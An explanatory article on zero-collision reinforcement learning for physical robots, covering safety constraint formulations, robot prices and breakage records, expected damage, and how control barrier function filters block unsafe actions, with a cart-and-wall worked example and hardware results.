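# Zero-collision learning in robots: verified safety constraints during exploration and the cost of hardware damage

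## Learning by trial and error, and what counts as a safety violation

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Robots have learned to walk, fly and handle objects this way, mostly in simulators, where a crash damages no hardware. On a physical robot, a crash can bend a gripper, burn out a motor or hurt someone nearby. Zero-collision learning aims to let a physical robot keep learning while additional software, backed by a mathematical proof, prevents every collision.

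### The parts of a learning problem

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024), a KUKA robot arm with seven joints learned to hit an air hockey puck into the opponent's goal. Fifty times a second, the arm's controller receives the *state*, 33 numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings at that moment, including the positions and velocities of the joints and the puck. It then sends out an *action*, here a desired speed for each joint. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the current state and action produce the next state, and they include all the physical effects, even the uneven air flow under the puck. After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when the arm hits the puck, when the puck moves fast and when it goes in. The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action, in this case a neural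 network. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode ends when the robot reaches its goal or falls.

Learning means adjusting the network to make the expected total reward as high as possible:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward at step t, and γ is a number at or just below 1 that, when below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The learner has no list of correct actions. It runs some episodes, adjusts the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely, and repeats the process with the new policy.

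A real robot has to estimate its state from sensors, and part of that estimate is always out of date. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose flight controller acts about 200 times a second but whose three-dimensional map updates only about twice a second. At 5 metres a second, such a drone would fly about 2.5 metres between map updates.

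To find better actions the robot has to try some whose results are uncertain, which is what *exploration* means. The usual way is to add random noise. In soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that Liu and colleagues used, the network outputs a centre μ and a spread σ for each component of the action, and the robot executes

a = tanh( μ(s) + σ(s)·ε )

where ε is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution and the function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Nothing in ε depends on where the table is.

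In *Fade to...Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated Fetch arm with pure noise for 50 steps at a time and measured how far the gripper strayed from its start. The furthest distance averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise, which is drawn independently at each step, and 61.4 centimetres with red noise, in which successive draws resemble each other. Red noise can push an arm against the boundaries of its workspace, but it also made the commands 19 times less jerky. Smoother commands matter because independent noise can damage motors and wear them out, a problem that *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) documents on three physical robots. Red noise therefore reduces wear on the joints but increases the risk that the arm hits something.

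Policy updates add to the trouble caused by noise. Because a neural network uses the same weights for all states, an update that improves the shot from the left side of the table may change what the arm does on the right, where nobody has watched it yet.

One way to avoid damaging hardware during exploration is to do all the exploring in a simulator. Liu and colleagues did most of theirs in simulation, where their policy scored on 87% of its attempts. On the physical table, the same policy scored on only 12%, because small errors in the simulated arm and puck spoiled shots that needed precise aim. The remaining learning had to happen on the real arm.

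### Constraints and the safe set

Engineers write a safety requirement as a function k of the state, with the condition

k(s) ≤ 0

The value is negative when the robot has room to spare, zero at the limit and positive when the robot violates the requirement. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q_max, k(s) = q − q_max. A speed limit gives k(s) = |v| − v_max. If a gripper must stay at least 2 centimetres above a table, k(s) = 2 − z, with z its height in centimetres, and if a robot at position p must keep a distance η from an obstacle at position o, k(s) = η − ‖p − o‖. The *safe set* contains the states in which every such constraint holds:

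C = { s : kᵢ(s) ≤ 0 for every i }

Even one arm over a bare table needs quite a few safety constraints. Liu and colleagues imposed 21: a lower and an upper limit for each of the seven joints, two bounds on the height of the tool at the arm's tip, three that keep the tool off the table's edges, and two that keep the elbow and the shoulder clear of the table.

A robot can be inside the safe set but unable to stay there. For example, a gripper moving down at 1 metre per second, with motors that can slow it by at most 10 metres per second squared, needs v²/2a = 0.05 metres, or 5 centimetres, to stop. If it is 1 centimetre above its lowest permitted height, it has not yet violated a constraint, but no action can now prevent the violation. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *NLBAC*, separate such states from those that already violate a constraint, and count both as unsafe. The robot needs to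 stay within an *invariant set*, a smaller region inside the safe set that a suitable controller can keep it from leaving. A control barrier function is a formula that defines such a region.

A safety violation can also occur without a collision. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) worked with limits on joint position, speed and torque as well as on collisions. They counted 10.04 violations per second on a real Unitree H1 humanoid, even though its policy had been trained with safety constraints. A joint turning slightly too fast counts as a violation, as does a limb coming too close to something, so the figure is not a crash rate. The lesser violations still matter because they can trigger a protective shutdown, and a humanoid that shuts down mid-stride is likely to fall.

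Designers can also set a limit with a margin, so that k(s) passes zero before anything touches. In some tasks, though, contact is the purpose, as with the puck. A proof covers only the constraints that somebody wrote down, so a robot that provably stays within its position limits can still wear out its gears.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Researchers use "safe reinforcement learning" for safety conditions of very different strength. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven of these conditions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) compares three of the seven that show the main differences.

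The weakest is an expected *cost budget*. The designer assigns a cost c to each step, say 1 if the robot violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and requires the expected total to stay within a budget d:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

A learning problem with such a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience. Cost has the same form as reward, so a learner can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and maximize the difference. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a budget for battery charge or wear, because some cost is tolerable there if it stays low on average. The usual budget in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated test tasks, is 25, but they reject a budget for collisions because they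 think it makes no sense to call any amount of catastrophic failure acceptable.

A stronger condition limits the probability that anything at all goes wrong in an episode:

P( sₜ ∈ C at every step t ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.01, at least 99 episodes in 100 must pass without a violation, on average. The *every-step constraint* is the strongest condition and requires k(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step of every episode. If the dynamics involve chance, it must hold with probability 1. Claims of safety at every step need careful reading, because one of the seven conditions in the survey applies at each step but requires only that the *expected* cost stay under a threshold.

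Suppose that a policy drives an arm into the table in 1 episode of 100, and that the collision ends the episode. At a cost of 1 per collision, the expected cost is 0.01 per episode, against a budget of 25. Even if the episode continued with the arm pressed against the table for 500 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, the expected cost would be only 5. The policy also satisfies the probability condition with δ = 0.01. But it fails the every-step constraint, and that failure is what damages hardware. The chance of at least one collision exceeds one half after 69 episodes. Liu and colleagues ran 3,000 episodes on their physical arm. Over that many, the expected number of collisions is 30, and learning stops if the first one breaks the wrist. To keep the chance of any collision in 3,000 episodes below 5%, the policy could collide in no more than about 1 episode in 60,000.

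The probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so Wachi and colleagues replace the probability condition with a small enough budget. If every unsafe step counts in full (γ = 1), a budget of 0.01 per episode guarantees δ = 0.01. A budget of 25 guarantees nothing useful, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two conditions are not equivalent. For example, if a robot hits the table in one of every 200 episodes and then stays against it for 500 steps, its policy satisfies the probability condition at δ = 0.01, but the expected cost of 2.5 per episode is far over the budget of 0.01.

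The differences disappear when the budget is exactly zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that the probability of a violation is also zero. Wagner and colleagues build their method on this fact. Test episodes alone cannot show that the expected total is zero, because a policy that collides in 1 of every 100 episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a collision. Guaranteeing safety at every step requires reasoning about the dynamics.

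### Safety during training and safety after it

Each of these conditions applies to a single policy, but a robot may go through thousands of policies while it learns. Wagner and colleagues state that their condition applies to the policy that training produces, and they assume that training takes place in a simulator or a controlled environment that contains the effects of violations. Most cost-budget methods converge on a safe policy, but the policies before it can violate the constraints, so Liu and colleagues consider these methods unsuitable for learning on a real robot. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between safety during training and the safety of the final policy in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

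The stricter aim is called *safe exploration*. Learning produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, each computed from data collected with the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues require kᵢ(s) ≤ 0 in every state of every trajectory of every policy in that sequence, including the first, when the robot has not yet learned anything. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise deals with constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training. A robot that must never crash cannot learn from crashes which actions to avoid, so it needs that information beforehand, for instance from a model of its dynamics, human demonstrations or a backup controller that can bring it to a stop.

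Mestres and colleagues offer an intermediate guarantee, which covers training but holds only with high probability. They choose each update so that, according to their estimates, it preserves the safety condition. They prove that if the first policy satisfies the condition, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, the policies after each of the next K updates also satisfy it, up to a small margin. Here δ̄ accounts for the risk that the sampled episodes are misleading, which is in addition to the collision probability δ that the condition itself permits.

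The formula of Mestres and colleagues requires more than 160,000 episodes before every update if the error in the estimated collision probability is allowed to contribute one percentage point to the margin and δ̄ is 0.001. At the air-hockey arm's rate of 3,000 episodes in about 24 hours, one update would take over seven weeks. Mestres and colleagues trained in simulation and transferred the finished policies to a humanoid and a small drone. They acknowledge that their implementation does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

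When a robot learns on its own hardware, which of these guarantees it can have from the first episode onwards depends on what assumptions hold for its dynamics, sensors and motors. The cost of a collision determines how strict a guarantee is worth having.

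## What a collision costs

Papers on safe exploration often justify it by the price of hardware. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) argue that robots are expensive and slow to repair, so even one failure can be costly. They tested their method on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint research arm whose successor sells for about $29,000. Wrecking an arm at that price would hurt most laboratories, but the argument is far stronger for the few robots that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

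### Robot prices

Several of the prices below come directly from buyers and sellers: a University of Arkansas bid record (2025), an MIT equipment page, and listings from the online marketplace Vention and the Chinese robot maker Unitree. The other prices come from secondary sources. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports a price range for the four-legged robot Spot from a director at its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics. *Ruka-v2* (2026), a paper on a much cheaper robotic hand, gives the price of the Shadow Hand, which moves its fingers with tendons. SVC Online's *Unitree Introducing* gives the starting prices of Unitree's H1 and G1 humanoids.

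| Robot | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB IRB 1200, industrial arm | $28,912 to $33,440 | June 2025 | University of Arkansas |
| ABB GoFa, arm for work beside people | $36,599 to $38,840 | June 2025 | University of Arkansas |
| Franka Research 3, research arm | $29,218 | May 2026 | Vention |
| Shadow Hand, dexterous hand | over $100,000 | March 2026 | *Ruka-v2* |
| Spot, quadruped | $175,000 to $300,000 | March 2026 | Angelo |
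| Unitree H1, humanoid | from $90,000 | July 2025 | SVC Online |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | from $16,000 | July 2025 | SVC Online |
| Unitree G1 EDU with dexterous hands | $60,000 (quote) | December 2025 | MIT |
| Unitree R1, humanoid | $4,900 to $5,900 | April 2026 | Unitree |

Only Spot costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and even its price is uncertain. *A US$100,000 robot dog is becoming standard in policing* (The Star, 2025) gives a much lower figure in its headline, while *Kan. City OKs $340K Robot Dog for Police After Narrow Council Vote* (2026) reports that Wichita's city council approved $340,000 for a single Boston Dynamics robot dog.

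After Spot, the Shadow Hand comes closest to fitting the premise. Mounted on a Franka arm, it forms a system worth about $130,000, with most of the value in the fingers and wrist. Other hands cost far less. *LEAP Hand* (2023) lists the widely used Allegro Hand at $16,000, and the cheapest hand compared in *Ruka-v2* costs about $1,300. The premise is wrong for industrial and research arms, which cost between a tenth and a quarter as much as a Spot.

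Humanoids are getting cheaper quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2026 that Unitree had cut its pre-tax pricing from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months. Unitree's cheapest offer is now a two-armed upper body that starts at $3,930 (CnTechPost, *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930*, 2026). But a laboratory can't always use the cheapest version. For the R1, Unitree lets customers do their own development only on the educational version, and gives its price only on request. The two G1 prices in the table suggest how large the price difference can be.

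### What breaks, and how often

Hardware damage from one collision costs at most about the price of the robot. In researchers' published records, a collision usually breaks a part and leaves the rest of the robot intact.

Legged robots tend to break where their limbs meet the ground. For *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers trained policies in simulation and ran them on small physical humanoids. Fast gaits and hard kicks broke the robots' knee gears. After the researchers added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton-metres, the gears rarely broke.

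A falling humanoid can also land on its most delicate parts. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) value a full-size humanoid's cameras and laser sensors at thousands of dollars. They trained a Unitree G1 to protect its hardware when it falls. Their reward function penalizes a blow to the head or hands 1,000 times as heavily as one to the shins or shoulders, because the head and hands cost more to replace and the robot depends on them more. The trained falls had 68% lower peak contact forces than unprotected ones and avoided 99% of the blows to vulnerable parts. Engineers can therefore lower the cost of a collision as well as its probability.

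Robots can also be damaged without a collision. *ASAP* (2025) reports that motors overheated and hardware failed while researchers collected data on agile movements, and that two G1 humanoids ended up "broken to some extent". In *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (2023), a physical arm learned to smash a simulated table tennis ball. The learned stroke ran along one joint's limit, which shortens the arm's life, so the researchers added a small penalty for reaching the limits.

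Robot hands also wear out and break in ways that a guarantee against collisions would not prevent. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that a larger wrist pulley made a Shadow Hand's wrist tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners made its finger tendons last five to ten times as long. The engineers also set the motors' torque limits manually, because this prevented breakages better than their automatic methods. The soft hand in *RBO Hand 3* (2022) has fingers that last at least 300 hours and smaller air-filled actuators that last at least 60 hours, and its designers made both easy to replace.

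*ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu et al., 2019) provides the most useful record of breakage rates. It describes two cheap robots designed for learning directly on hardware, a three-fingered hand for $3,500 and a quadruped for $4,200. Over 12 months, one site logged about 9,000 hours of training and 19 broken motors, or one per 474 hours. A second site logged 5,000 hours and 10 broken motors, or one per 500 hours. The hand has nine motors, so a motor can't have cost more than about $390. Replacing all 29 would have cost at most $11,300, or 80 cents per hour of training. The count includes the period when the robots were still being developed, and it doesn't separate collisions from wear, though Ahn and colleagues do blame repeated impacts for the screws that kept working loose.

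*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a $2,200 quadruped that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. A leg broke during one of the 80-minute trials, possibly because of a missing screw, and the researchers repaired it within ten minutes. During development, they also saw worn foot tips, cracked leg housings and a fractured hip cover. They shortened the initial phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot.

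Falls are harder on some small humanoids than on others. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a $6,000 robot that withstands up to 7 falls before it breaks. A repair takes 21 minutes of 3D printing and 14 minutes of assembly. The larger robot in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) fell 38 times, sometimes on concrete, and had two failures, from loose screws and glue. After most falls it was running again within 3 to 5 seconds.

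*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers a much larger group of 96 robots, which completed 9,834 episodes in one day. Nine of the 30 faults that day were in hardware, including joints, batteries and sensors, a rate of about one hardware fault per 1,100 episodes. About half of these lasted 8 minutes or less and the longest lasted 72, so few can have involved serious damage. The robots started with a policy taught by human experts.

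Robots that learn from scratch fall far more often. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated quadruped fell 17,723 times while learning a recovery policy, the controller meant to take over later when the robot is in danger. The falls occurred over two million 0.05-second steps, which would take about 28 hours on hardware, with a fall about every six seconds. If a physical robot broke every seventh fall, as ToddlerBot does at best, it would need about 2,500 repairs. At 35 minutes each, they would take nearly 1,500 hours.

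There seems to be no systematic record linking collisions during learning to broken parts, repair costs and lost time. Researchers usually mention breakages briefly, in a paragraph on reliability or limitations, and almost never say what the repair cost. Long repairs are the least documented. According to *LEAP Hand*, owners of a Shadow Hand or an Allegro Hand must send it back to the manufacturer for repair. This could easily take weeks, but there are no published turnaround times. The published breakage rates probably understate the problem, since a project that ends with a broken robot may never become a paper.

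### Expected damage

A simple formula shows which of these numbers matter:

expected damage = episodes × chance of a damaging collision per episode × cost of a repair

Suppose a robot runs 3,000 episodes, as the air hockey arm did in about 24 hours. If each episode has a 1 in 500 chance of a damaging collision and each repair costs $20,000, the expected number of repairs is 6 and the expected damage is $120,000. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected damage falls to $12,000. The collision rates and the repair cost are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for such an arm.

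A $20,000 repair is plausible for a Spot or a Shadow Hand but high for most of the other machines. It is more than the price of a basic G1 and about two thirds of the price of a Franka arm. The same collision rate can therefore cost laboratories very different amounts. If all six collisions destroyed the robot, the loss would be $13,200 with the Open Ant, about $175,000 with a Franka arm and at least $1.05 million with a Spot.

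Reducing the chance of a collision from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 saves $108,000 in this example. Eliminating the remaining collisions saves only another $12,000. If a proof of safety takes more than $12,000 of engineering time, it costs more than the repairs it prevents in a single run. The proof could still pay for itself if the laboratory repeats the experiment many times or uses the same safety software for other tasks.

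The damage also varies widely between runs, which the average does not show. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, about 55% of such runs finish without a damaging collision. The other 45% incur at least one bill of $20,000, which a laboratory with a small budget may be unable to pay.

Downtime adds to the cost of each repair. If a repair took two weeks and each idle day cost $500 in salaries and delayed work, a collision would cost $27,000 instead of $20,000, and six would cost $162,000. The six repairs would also extend a one-day experiment to about twelve weeks. For a laboratory with only one robot, the delay may matter more than the money. A fault barely slows a fleet. In the 96-robot run, the fleet completed 99% as many episodes in the ten minutes after a typical fault as in the ten minutes before, and faults of all kinds took up 1.3% of the robots' time.

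### Damage to surroundings and people

A robot's price does not indicate how much damage it can do to other things. A $29,000 arm may be working next to a more expensive microscope, so the formula needs a separate term for damage to other objects, with its own probability and repair cost.

Injuries are even less related to price. The R1 costs $5,900 and weighs about 29 kilograms, and Unitree tells users to keep a safe distance from it at all times. Futurism describes a video in which a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, thrashed on the ground and hit a man in the nose. The man, apparently its operator, had tried to stop it from falling. Eren Chen, who says he works for the robotics firm Booster Robotics, blamed a policy trained to do whatever it takes to get up again. Futurism also cites a whistleblower at the humanoid maker Figure AI, who warned that the company's robots could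 crush a human skull. He recalled that one had malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and left a deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. The calculation above would not count such an accident if the robot itself was undamaged.

People are often close to a robot while it learns. Operators in the 96-robot run reset the workspace between episodes, and Lupu and colleagues had to free their robot from its own cables. The 1.2-kilogram Open Ant poses little risk to people nearby, but a 35-kilogram humanoid may injure someone who steps in to protect it from damage.

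Even if the formula includes a price for injuries, as insurers' calculations do, a low average over thousands of episodes does not help the person the robot hits, who may have had no say in the experiment. Wagner and colleagues' objection to cost budgets for catastrophic failures is strongest when people can be hurt.

### When zero is the right target

Zero collisions is the right target when a single one would end the project or injure someone. A laboratory may own only one prototype, or one hand that only the manufacturer can repair. Its researchers can't spread the loss over many robots, so a 45% chance of a damaging collision is too high even if the expected repair cost is modest. Zero is also the right target for a robot of any price that shares a room with people and is heavy or fast enough to hurt them. Even a constraint proven to hold at every step does not ensure that the physical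 robot never collides, because the proof rests on assumptions that may be false.

A low collision rate is enough when a collision only wastes a few minutes and breaks a printed part, and can't hurt anyone. Lupu and colleagues gave the Open Ant motors that are large for its size and joints that keep its legs from touching each other, so that the robot tolerates random exploration. For hardware like this, practice in a simulator or a person at the stop button may prevent enough collisions. Insisting on zero would also slow learning, because a filter cautious enough to prevent every impact will sometimes block harmless actions from which the robot could have learned.

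Frequent repairs can complicate learning even when the parts are cheap. A new leg or motor may behave a little differently from the old one, so the policy has to adapt. ToddlerBot also needs its joints recalibrated after every repair, although that takes less than a minute.

A single robot can also have both kinds of target. Its designers might require a minimum distance from people at every step but allow light contact between the gripper and the table within a cost budget. They then need a proof only for the constraints the robot must never violate.

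## How a barrier function blocks an unsafe action

A *safety filter* is a program that checks each action before the robot executes it and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which turns the requirement to stay inside an invariant set into a condition on the current action. A computer can check that condition hundreds of times a second.

### The barrier condition

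The method applies to robots whose dynamics have the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, u is the action and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The term f(x) describes what happens when the action is zero, for example when the robot coasts or falls. The term g(x)u is the effect of the action, and doubling the action doubles it. Robots that move by motor forces or torques usually fit this form.

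A barrier function h gives each state a number that is positive inside the set where the robot must stay, zero on its boundary and negative outside. (The constraints k(s) ≤ 0 had the opposite sign.) As the robot moves, h changes at the rate ∇h·(f + gu), where the gradient ∇h lists how steeply h rises with each component of the state. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

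Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state, at least one action within the motors' limits satisfies the condition.

The condition makes the set h ≥ 0 invariant. Deep inside the set α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, and on the boundary h may not fall at all. With α(h) = h, the condition implies

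h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))·e^(−t)

and the right-hand side stays positive forever if the robot starts inside the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the general argument to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on its boundary. The theorem has technical requirements: the gradient must not vanish on the boundary, and the controller's output must not jump as the state changes. Ames and colleagues also give a converse for bounded sets. If any controller can keep the robot inside such a set, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some α.

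Outside the set, h and α(h) are negative, so the condition forces h to rise and the robot to move back toward the set. This helps when sensor noise or a model error has pushed the robot slightly across the boundary.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is d = 1 metre from a wall and moves toward it at v = 1.5 metres per second. Its action is an acceleration a, and it can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. An emergency stop from speed v takes v²/(2·2) = v²/4 metres, so a natural barrier function is the room that would remain after one:

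h = d − v²/4 = 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375

The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and v²/4 changes at the rate (v/2)·a. Together they give ḣ = −v − (v/2)a, which is −1.5 − 0.75a at this moment. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes

−1.5 − 0.75a ≥ −0.4375, so a ≤ −1.42

If the policy proposes an acceleration of +1, the filter replaces it with braking at 1.42 metres per second squared. As long as the policy keeps proposing +1, the filter continues to brake and h decays exactly as e^(−t). After one second the cart is about 18 centimetres from the wall and moving at 25 centimetres per second. After two seconds it is 6 centimetres away and moving at 6 centimetres per second. In this model, the cart keeps getting closer to the wall but never reaches it.

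For any speed v toward the wall, the condition is a ≤ −2 + 2h/v. While h is at least zero, the right-hand side is never below −2, so the robot can always brake hard enough to satisfy it. This makes h a valid barrier function, and it holds because the formula for h includes the braking limit.

The choice of α sets how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = h, the filter makes a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second brake once it is within 2.06 metres of the wall, although the cart could stop in 0.56 metres. With α(h) = 5h, the cart can coast at that speed until it is 0.86 metres away, and at 1 metre the filter only reduces the proposed action from +1 to +0.92. With a steeper α, the filter intervenes less but brakes later and harder, which leaves less room for delays and modelling errors. Ames and colleagues describe earlier methods that did not let h fall anywhere in the set. For the cart,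 that rule would require full braking at any distance from the wall.

### Why distance alone is not enough

If h were simply the distance d, then ḣ would be −v, and the condition would not include the acceleration, because acceleration affects distance only through speed.

With α(h) = h, the condition at 2 metres from the wall is −1.5 + 2 ≥ 0. This is true whatever the cart does, so the filter would let it accelerate at full power. At 1 metre the condition becomes −1.5 + 1 ≥ 0, which no action can satisfy. A filter built on d therefore switches abruptly from permitting every action to permitting none as the cart approaches the wall.

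In control theory, d has *relative degree* two because the action first appears in its second derivative. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the basic barrier condition requires relative degree one. Most position limits on robots don't meet this requirement, because motors produce forces, which produce accelerations.

One remedy is to put the speed into h, as the cart's formula does. Another is the *exponential* barrier function, which keeps h = d but places a condition on its second derivative:

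ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + p₁p₂h ≥ 0

The designer chooses the positive constants p₁ and p₂. If both are 2, the cart's condition is a ≤ 4d − 4v. At 1 metre and 1.5 metres per second, this requires full braking at 2 metres per second squared. At the same distance and 1.9 metres per second, it requires 3.6 metres per second squared, which the brakes cannot deliver, although the cart could still stop in 0.90 metres. This form is easy to write for any joint or distance, but it does not include the motors' limits, so the designer has to check separately that the motors can meet the condition.

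Unlike a cart, a walking robot has no simple formula for its stopping distance, so finding a valid h for it is itself a problem that engineers often approach through backup policies.

### The filter, step by step

At each control step the policy receives the state and proposes an action u_p, exploration noise included. The filter then finds the permitted action closest to the proposal:

minimize ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ 0 and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

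The filter solves a *quadratic program*, which minimizes a squared quantity subject to constraints that are linear in the unknown. The barrier condition is linear in the action u because u enters the dynamics linearly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this combination of barrier functions and quadratic programs, along with its proof. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The designer can add one barrier condition for each obstacle or joint limit.

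With a single condition and no motor limits, the program has an exact solution that needs no solver. Write c for the value of the condition's left-hand side at the proposed action. When c is negative, the answer is

u = u_p − c·(∇h·g)ᵀ / ‖∇h·g‖²

For the cart, c = −1.5 − 0.75 + 0.4375 = −1.8125 and ∇h·g = −0.75, which again gives 1 − 2.42 = −1.42. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives such closed-form filters because general-purpose solvers can be too slow for very fast control loops.

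With several conditions, the program may have no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when safety conditions and motor limits conflict in this way, and derives tests that rule out such conflicts over a whole region for robots with linear dynamics. Without such a test, the software needs a fallback for steps where no action meets every condition, and the proof of invariance does not cover those steps.

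The robot executes the filtered action, and the learner records the state, an action, the reward and the next state. The recorded action could be the +1 that the policy proposed or the −1.42 that the cart executed. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that the right choice depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from actions chosen by the current policy, so it has to record the proposed action. It then treats the filter as part of the environment, where choosing to accelerate near a wall results in braking. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from actions chosen by any means, so it can record either one. If it records the executed action, it learns from the filter's corrections.

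### The first combination with reinforcement learning

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) was the first work to put a barrier filter around model-free reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from rewards without using a model of the dynamics. *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (2018) had already combined barrier functions with a different kind of learning, for a small robot that moves on brushes.

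The filter of Cheng and colleagues does use a model. It starts from a rough one and corrects it with data, through a statistical method that also estimates how wrong the correction may be. The filter then assumes the worst error within that estimate. Because a computer acts in steps, the barrier condition takes the form

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)·h(sₜ)

with η between 0 and 1, so h may lose at most a fraction η of its value per step. If the filter always finds a suitable action, the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ comes from the confidence level of the error estimate. When no suitable action exists, the program picks the one that violates the condition least.

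Cheng and colleagues also changed what the policy learns from. With a plain filter, the policy may keep proposing to drive into an obstacle while the filter keeps steering around it, so each update improves a policy that the robot never executes. Their algorithm, RL-CBF, starts the next policy from the corrected behavior by adding all the corrections from earlier rounds to the network's output. Storing every earlier network would be impractical, so a second network learns to approximate the sum of those corrections. Errors in this approximation do not affect safety because the filter still checks the final proposal.

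In one of two simulated tests of the algorithm, a motor had to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the filter's model overstated both the mass and the length by 40%. The pendulum never left the safe range with the filter, but left it repeatedly when the same learning algorithms ran without the filter. By the last round, the filter had stopped intervening. The test was fairly easy because the motor could accelerate the pendulum more than three times as hard as gravity could at the edge of the range.

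In the other simulation, the fourth of five cars in a line learned to save fuel while keeping at least 2 metres from its neighbors. Almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training, while no trial with the filter broke the 2-metre limit. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy, but its car still kept its distance throughout, which shows that safety did not depend on successful learning.

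Cheng and colleagues assumed they were given a valid h, which they call a significant assumption. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many barrier-based methods still require a known barrier function, and most also need some prior model of the dynamics. Their method learns both the barrier function and the dynamics with neural networks, but they tested it only in simulation.

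### Barrier filters on physical robots

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, physical robots ran policies that had been learned in simulation. None of the robots was learning during these runs.

Muraccioli and colleagues built the most complete filter, for the Unitree H1 humanoid and a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm. Their quadratic program chooses joint accelerations and converts them into torques. Joint speeds then have relative degree one, and joint positions and distances between body parts get exponential barriers. For a joint at angle q with upper limit q₊, the condition is

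q̈ ≤ −λq̇ + (λ²/4ζ²)(q₊ − q)

where λ sets how late and how hard the filter brakes the joint, and ζ ≥ 1 adds damping. The filter also estimates outside forces and modelling errors from the robot's motion and corrects for them. On the H1 it runs 400 times a second, ten times as often as the policy, and takes about 0.35 milliseconds per step.

The Kinova policy had no safety training. In ordinary reaching movements, the filter caused no measurable change. When the arm started from a posture that was not in the policy's training, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

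On the H1, the filter cut the 10.04 violations per second to 0.80, in runs of about a minute. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two versions, one that keeps the torques as close as possible to the policy's and one that does the same for the accelerations. Their counts for each kind of limit, in violations per second, show where the improvement came from:

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, closest torque | Filter, closest acceleration |
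|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

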